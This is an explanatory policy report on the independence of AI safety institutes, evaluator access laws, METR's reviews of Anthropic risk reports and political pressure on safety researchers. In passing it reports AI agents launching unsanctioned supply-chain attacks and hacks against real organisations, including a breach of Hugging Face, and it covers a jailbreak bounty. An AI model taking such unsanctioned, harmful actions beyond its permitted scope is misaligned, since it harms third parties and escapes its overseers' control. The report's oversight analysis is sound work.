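The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024, and the initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

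President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to scientists who partner with the US AI Safety Institute. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. Disinformation researchers could use such tools to study deepfakes.

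The instructions did not tell anyone to alter a result, but they gave researchers who wanted to keep working with the institute a reason to describe their work differently or to choose other work. More than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium, so the change reached many researchers outside government.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a charge the administration had also made against disinformation research. The centre's current mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research, so it partly serves the companies whose models it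 tests.

CAISI's work changed less than its name. It kept testing models and in 2025 published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but soon replaced him. Axios reports that he lasted four days. A department official said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that Burns was still being onboarded when the department decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use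 its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Although an agency can reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer, the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, and Burns had also worked for OpenAI. If the Post's account is right, the White House was probably less worried about industry ties in general than about Anthropic in particular.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 20 July. He left six weeks after news of the publishing halt, but the timing alone does not show a connection. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

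### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's account, says CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

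The order also gave other agencies a large role in testing. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, so an intelligence agency now controls the release of some of the most important results.

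The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This serious reason would apply under any president. Criminals can use published scores to choose a model. A description of how testers got past a safeguard could help someone repeat it before the developer fixes the flaw. Tests for weapons may also draw on classified knowledge, and companies may stop sharing non-public details if they expect a report to include them.

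But the centre has still published some work since the halt. NIST's list includes assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, a joint assessment with Britain, guidance on handling incidents, and a draft document open for comment until February 2027. The last report on the list devoted to an American model is a joint one with Britain from December 2024. This suggests that CAISI was publishing separate reviews only of Chinese models even before June 2026.

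There is a security argument for treating Chinese and American models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and look for its weaknesses, so a report on it reveals little that others couldn't find themselves. A company that runs its model on its own servers can still fix a flaw if nobody publicises it first. However, even if the reports on Chinese models are accurate, someone who reads only those will learn that Chinese models lag behind American ones, but very little about the American models' flaws. A month after the halt, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also included Mythos Preview's score for building cyberattacks, so officials evidently do not treat all such scores as secret.

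The administration has less reason to hide the rules for testing, because an attacker would gain little from learning how long a review lasts or who conducts it. Researchers need those facts to judge whether the reviews are any good. The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement that had followed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the non-profit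 Protect Democracy Project.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. The government could meet much of this request by publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the flaws, and giving the full report to a congressional committee in private. Without such disclosure, nobody outside the executive branch can tell whether officials have softened a finding.

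### A new name and an office in the White House

In September 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

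Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House depends on the industry's co-operation because its safety policy is voluntary and Trump has asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". A report that embarrasses a company could make it less willing to co-operate. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding, but the halt on publishing makes such a change much harder to detect.

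Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it needs. Its funding of $10 million a year is no higher than in 2024 and is about an eighth of what Britain's institute gets. In half a year, METR raised commitments worth seven times the centre's annual funding.

The centre also seems to have had little influence on the government's most forceful action against an AI company so far. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If a rival executive's concerns can prompt such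 an order, the government's own testers would be more useful with better access to decision-makers.

Both readings could be true, because the same office could take the centre's warnings seriously in private and keep them from the public. The centre would then have more influence but less independence. The halt has already happened, while the benefits are still hypothetical because the centre's funding had not grown by the time of the Associated Press report.

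A small budget affects independence too, because the centre must rely on partners for work it cannot afford. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops advanced models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Scale has the expertise to make a good test, but a government that wants a neutral one should not have to get it from a company partly owned by an AI developer.

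### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was concerned that this left biased AI systems out of the AI Security Institute's remit.

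AISI has interpreted its new remit fairly broadly. The publications on its website include a September 2025 study of whether chatbots misinform voters, a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Much of this work is close to disinformation research.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute guarantees its right to publish. Ministers could therefore stop its reports much as American officials stopped CAISI's, but they have so far let it criticise named companies. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on.

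The institute has also published damaging information about itself. During one of its own cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident and changed its testing procedures, according to MLex. In October it published a further investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real supply-chain attack. Since the institute reported this failure, it is probably not hiding many smaller ones, although outsiders cannot see the findings it withholds.

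The British institute's published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also weaken the American case for a general halt. The American order covers the same kind of model, and the British reports can describe how capable a model is without giving readers a working attack. American agencies may hold more sensitive results, which would justify withholding those results but not every review.

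Most of the companies that Britain's institute criticises are foreign, so British ministers have less reason than their American counterparts to protect them. But they still have reason to go easy on these companies, because the institute tests models by agreement and could lose access if it annoyed a developer.

The government can also influence how people understand a report without changing it. Ministers' staff mentioned in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but in a sentence whose main point was that "huge strides are being made". Both statements may be true. Journalists could check the emphasis against the institute's published report.

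The institute also funds outside researchers. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced support for 60 projects on making AI systems act as intended, with £27 million from the institute and its partners. The funding pays for work that universities might otherwise be unable to do, but it gives a government body some say over which questions they study.

### The European AI Office and its scientific panel

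The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and promotes European AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through independent experts, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that refuse. The American and British institutes have no comparable powers.

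The European AI Office has limited independence from politics despite its powers. It is a department of the European Commission, which appoints its head and negotiates with the United States over trade and technology rules. The Commission has already faced American threats over the Digital Services Act, and similar threats could affect decisions about AI models.

The AI Act adds a scientific panel of independent experts as a partial safeguard. Panel members may not have ties to AI developers or take instructions from anyone, and they must publish their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert". They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

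The Commission selects the experts, however, and may choose not to act on an alert. The panel's value therefore depends partly on whether the public finds out when this happens. The law's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and public security, and the Commission took months to publish even its decision to fine X. Still, an expert on the panel has a legal right to refuse instructions, while an American or British official who tests models works for a minister or cabinet secretary.

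The EU has the strongest powers to obtain information, and Britain has the best record of publishing it. None of the three bodies has a guaranteed right to publish an unwelcome finding.

| | American institute (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the commerce secretary; part of NIST | Government decision; part of the technology department | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
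| Appointment of the head | Commerce Department, reportedly subject to White House objections | Technology department, under civil service rules | European Commission |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Right to publish | No guarantee; officials halted public model reviews in June 2026, though reports on Chinese models continue | No guarantee; publishes regularly, including criticism of named models | No guarantee; must protect trade secrets and public security |
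| Power to compel access | None, though its parent department can use export controls against a developer | None | Can demand information and access, backed by fines |

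## What do AI laws give outside safety researchers?

A president or minister can stop a government institute from publishing, so the public also depends on outside researchers to check AI models. AI laws in the European Union, California and New York make companies disclose more about their models, but none lets an outsider test a model without the developer's consent. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 under terms that let Anthropic veto the review.

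| | Right to test a model | Protection from legal action for testing | Information to check | Protection for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only for the AI Office and experts it appoints | A promise by companies that signed the code, to evaluators they have accepted | Some published summaries; full reports go to the AI Office | Yes, for reporting breaches of the Act |
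| California's SB 53 | None | None | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | Much the same as in California | Nothing new, but general labour law applies |

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, so a university that trains a small model to study deception does not have to meet the Act's requirements. But the exemption does not help a researcher who wants to study a company's model, because it does not give her access.

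Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafting was led by independent experts, assumes that these duties will apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

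Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions, one for models similar to one already shown to be safe and one for companies that could not find a qualified evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator, so it could pass over its critics. The think tank interface proposed that companies be allowed the second exemption only after a four-week search, and that the AI Office accredit evaluators. Accreditation would make it harder to hire a friendly but unqualified tester. It would also let a regulator help decide who counts as independent, as the DSA already does for vetted researchers.

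After a model's release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning where available. Signatories also promise not to sue evaluators or cut them off because of their tests or findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. Signatories can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

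These terms are good for the researchers who get them, but the companies write the selection criteria, and the code does not say how many evaluators are adequate. A rejected applicant gets neither the access nor the promise. Under the DSA, a researcher can ask a regulator to order a platform to hand over data, and that law now covers ChatGPT. But the data would not let her test an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards.

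The AI Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the AI Office will object if a company picks weak evaluators. A company may also comply without signing the code, as Meta chose to do in 2025, and then it has made no promise to evaluators.

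The chairs who led the drafting named whistleblower protection as a remaining gap and asked for a dedicated, anonymous reporting channel. The AI Office opened one in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors who learn of a breach through their work.

### What California and New York require

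California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his company argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

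Published frameworks give researchers specific claims to check. If a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, an outsider can look for the results. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally describe what they removed and why.

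Researchers will learn less from incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers will have to rely on an anonymised summary that the office must produce each year from 2027.

SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a manager able to act on it. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on general labour law, and outside evaluators get no protection from this part of the act.

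New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it close to California's law. The act gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo used to head. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law already protects employees and many individual contractors who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

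### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

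Supporters of an override argue that a company cannot build a different model for each state, and that California should not make policy for the whole country. This concern is reasonable for AI law in general but less persuasive for rules on catastrophic risk, because New York largely copied California's. If an override came without a federal replacement, researchers would lose the published frameworks and SB 53's whistleblower protection.

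Congress had still not passed a general override of state AI laws in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Nathan Calvin objected that it would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would keep the government from choosing who may evaluate models, but it would also let companies hire whoever they liked.

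### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. It is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and create a board committee to review the results. According to the accord, it may make sense to write these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

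Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that its scope and enforcement were unclear on the day it was announced. The accord commits Google, Meta and xAI to outside scrutiny, along with the two companies that METR has reviewed most often. But an auditor who reports to a company's board does a different job from a researcher who publishes, because the board can fix a problem the auditor finds without telling anyone else.

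### What METR could see at Anthropic

Researchers can test an open model such as GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission. They can pay to use the public versions of the leading American models, but only with the safeguards on and often without seeing the full written reasoning. They need a company's help to learn how it uses its models internally or what its monitoring has caught.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much outside review depends on the terms of access. In May 2026, METR examined an earlier risk report and called the evidence inadequate to show that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared that the model could not do such work. For that review, METR had seen non-public material, including five passages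 redacted from the public report (METR, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

In August Anthropic wrote internal and public versions of a new report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe. The three METR researchers relied entirely on the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions after the company's comments.

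METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

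Anthropic published severe criticism that it could have blocked, which counts in its favour. But if the company had vetoed a review, readers would probably never have heard of it. The power to veto also adds to the pressure on METR to stay on good terms with developers.

METR had better terms for its review of another part of the same report, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose those redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to a finding. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

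In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, it put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public sentence was consistent with the internal estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two.

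On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators are involved and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This arrangement is much closer to independence, but no law obliges Anthropic to continue it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share their conclusions.

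The public still has to trust the evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this trust is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Without agreed standards like those financial auditors use to check accounts, safety evaluators often have to rely on judgement, which other researchers can challenge only if they can see the evidence behind it.

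Funding for evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic has also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Government money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies but expose them to cancellations like those American grantees faced in 2025. A pool with many contributors would be safer, as long as no single donor could close it.

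### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company such as Anthropic, so they test models as ordinary customers. Testing a safeguard usually means sending requests that the terms of service forbid, and the company can close their accounts for it. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

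Researchers also fear lawsuits and prosecution, though these have been much rarer. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy may not cover someone testing whether a chatbot is biased or deceptive, and companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' real obstacles were terms of service and account bans rather than that law.

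The safe harbour proposed in the open letter of March 2024 would deal with both problems. A company would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing its models in good faith, as long as they follow its rules for reporting flaws. An independent body could help decide who qualifies, so that the company could not favour friendly researchers. Congress or a state could make the protection from lawsuits binding, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes it.

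Developers have good reason to be wary. Someone who asks a model how to make a virus more dangerous may be testing its safeguards or planning an attack, and the two requests can look identical. Amodei says Anthropic has detected and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If the company had to leave suspicious accounts open during an investigation, an attacker could keep using the model in the meantime. An AI agent in a badly designed cyber test can also harm people outside the test, as the British institute discovered.

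These risks justify limiting the protection from account bans more than the protection from lawsuits. A company could still block a dangerous request at once and suspend the account, as long as the researcher could appeal to someone outside the company. Researchers in biology or cybersecurity could register before they begin. The EU code already has conditions that exclude people who steal data or make threats. The hard cases would be about whether a critic acted in good faith, and the company should not be the only one to decide that.

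Some developers already pay outsiders to find flaws. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that defeated all the biological safeguards it was testing in ChatGPT agent. The company chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. It is sensible to keep a working method of getting help with a weapon secret, but the agreement also lets OpenAI decide whether the public learns that its safeguards failed.

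## Has political pressure reached AI safety researchers outside government?

AI safety researchers who don't work for developers depend on them for access to models, and many depend on a few private donors for money. In September 2026 senior US officials began attacking effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that some of those donors support. The Trump administration had already cancelled disinformation researchers' grants, investigated watchdog organisations and barred some of their leaders from the country. By early December there was no public sign that it had done any of this to an AI safety research group. The closest any official had come was a 2024 letter in which a senator asked the Justice Department to investigate a British think tank.

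### The attacks on effective altruism

Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. The movement dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Supporters first concentrated on causes like preventing malaria and improving the welfare of farm animals. Some later decided that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and many took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to help prevent that. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency platform FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's best-known supporter and was later convicted of fraud.

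Officials began attacking the effective altruism movement after AI agents hacked outside companies and after industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for slower development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who formerly ran the administration's AI policy, described organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

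About a week later, a memo began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work there, although some news stories have called it a "White House memo." The adviser accuses effective altruists of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families" (some of them worry that shrimp can suffer). The adviser also names Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the movement's network. Neither identifies as an effective altruist, although Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

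*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats the posts as a campaign by the administration, and several officials did use the same theme within days of each other. The memo cannot have started the campaign, because it appeared after the first posts. Its author wrote it with Trump in mind, so it was probably meant to keep Trump's attention on the subject and on Amodei.

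The administration argues that the regulation these groups want would let China overtake the United States. Forlini adds that officials fear a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI companies' shares have pushed up. These are ordinary reasons to oppose a policy, and the Vullo ruling leaves officials free to argue them forcefully. But much of the campaign was about the movement's other beliefs, such as its views on shrimp, and had little to do with AI. Those beliefs have no bearing on whether a warning that an agent hacked a company is true.

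Effective altruists are an easy target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% leaned left, and most were young, male, white and highly educated. The movement also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

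The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, which suggests that most did not share Trump's view that the danger was a hoax. Forlini also suggests that anti-AI feeling has grown since the campaign began, but a single poll cannot show a trend, and any increase could just as well have come from the hacking incidents or the companies' own warnings.

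The effective altruism movement says it is growing again. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October and said that people were now curious about the movement, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

### Senator Cruz's letter

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. He suspected GovAI of breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal" to register with the department.

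Some facts supported Cruz's accusation. GovAI's leaders are based in Britain, and its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI. A draft federal guide on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. The week of the letter, GovAI was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI safety institute. These details come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

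The legal argument was less convincing. The passages of FARA that Cruz quoted require someone who acts for a foreign principal to register. He called GovAI the principal but concluded that it should register, without making clear who was acting for whom. He might have had a better case against its American subsidiary, which he called a shell with a "virtual office". He also did not allege that the British government had given GovAI orders, and holding a conference together does not show that GovAI took instructions. GovAI told FedScoop that it was strictly independent.

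Cruz also objected to GovAI's opinions. He complained that it seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, and he warned that European AI rules would bring censorship. Neither point is relevant to whether an organisation is a foreign agent. The censorship warning is close to the charge that Republicans were making against disinformation researchers.

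There is no public sign that the Justice Department acted on the letter. USCNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits* lists dozens of similar letters since 2018, from members of both parties, about targets including the Brookings Institution, Al Jazeera and a Saudi-funded golf league. GovAI is the only AI safety or governance research group on the list. One letter among so many is weak evidence of a plan to suppress AI safety research, though it could still worry a British group that wanted to work in Washington.

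### Have other inquiries followed?

Congress has become much more willing to investigate non-profits. USCNL (2025) counted at least 43 investigations in the 2023–2024 Congress and, by October 2026, at least 85 in the current one. But USCNL's tracker, *Congressional Investigations*, lists none from June to October 2026 that names an AI safety research group. The tracker covers only selected investigations, and committees can also make inquiries in private, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that Congress has left these groups alone.

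Several of the 2026 inquiries concern AI, but they are about opposition to data centres. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was using American non-profits to turn the public against data centres. Much of the suspicion falls on groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. In September two House committees accused some non-profits they linked to the Chinese Communist Party of "disinformation campaigns" against data centres, and asked the IRS to examine the groups' tax status.

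These inquiries have a legitimate basis. In a July letter to the Justice Department, six House Republicans cited OpenAI's report of China-linked influence operations targeting American debates about AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). But agreeing with a Chinese broadcaster is not evidence of working for China, since Americans can also oppose a data centre because it might raise their electricity bills.

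Political pressure could reach AI safety researchers later. The July letter asked whether "any organizations" that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA, and some safety groups have views on export controls. According to Nomani's *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (2026), Cotton's letter mentioned Xue Lan, a Chinese government adviser who had spoken at an event on the "existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders helped organise. Researchers who want the two countries to co-operate on AI risks have to talk to people like Xue.

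The Senate Finance Committee members' letter about the reported IRS plans named no AI safety group, and there is no public sign that a federal agency has attached a condition to its grants to penalise AI safety research. The nearest case is Cruz's inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on AI policy but does not test models. As Commerce Committee chairman, he accused it of using federal grant money to promote "left-wing AI laws" in the states, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Congress has a proper interest in how grantees spend public money, but Cruz also called the group "woke" and objected to the content of the laws, which would not matter if he were only asking whether it had misspent a grant.

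Meanwhile, members of Congress put pressure on OpenAI, often using safety researchers' arguments. On 10 September, senators from both parties demanded information about how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, an AI start-up (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, relied on recent warnings about AI's existential risk, according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until there was independent oversight (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). Disinformation researchers had no such support from Republicans when Congress investigated them.

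### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration has gone much further against Anthropic than against any research group. It labelled the company a supply chain risk in 2026 for limiting how the Pentagon could use its technology. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism, accusing it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

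This was pressure on a developer over the limits it had set on its product. A military that dislikes a supplier's terms can reasonably buy from someone else. Calling the supplier a security risk goes further, because it can also scare off other customers. Even if the label was retaliation, Anthropic was defending its right to decide how customers use its models. Researchers need different freedoms, such as choosing what to study and publishing what they find. An evaluator like METR has no weapons policy that a government could press it to drop. Anthropic has itself held the power to veto one of METR's reviews.

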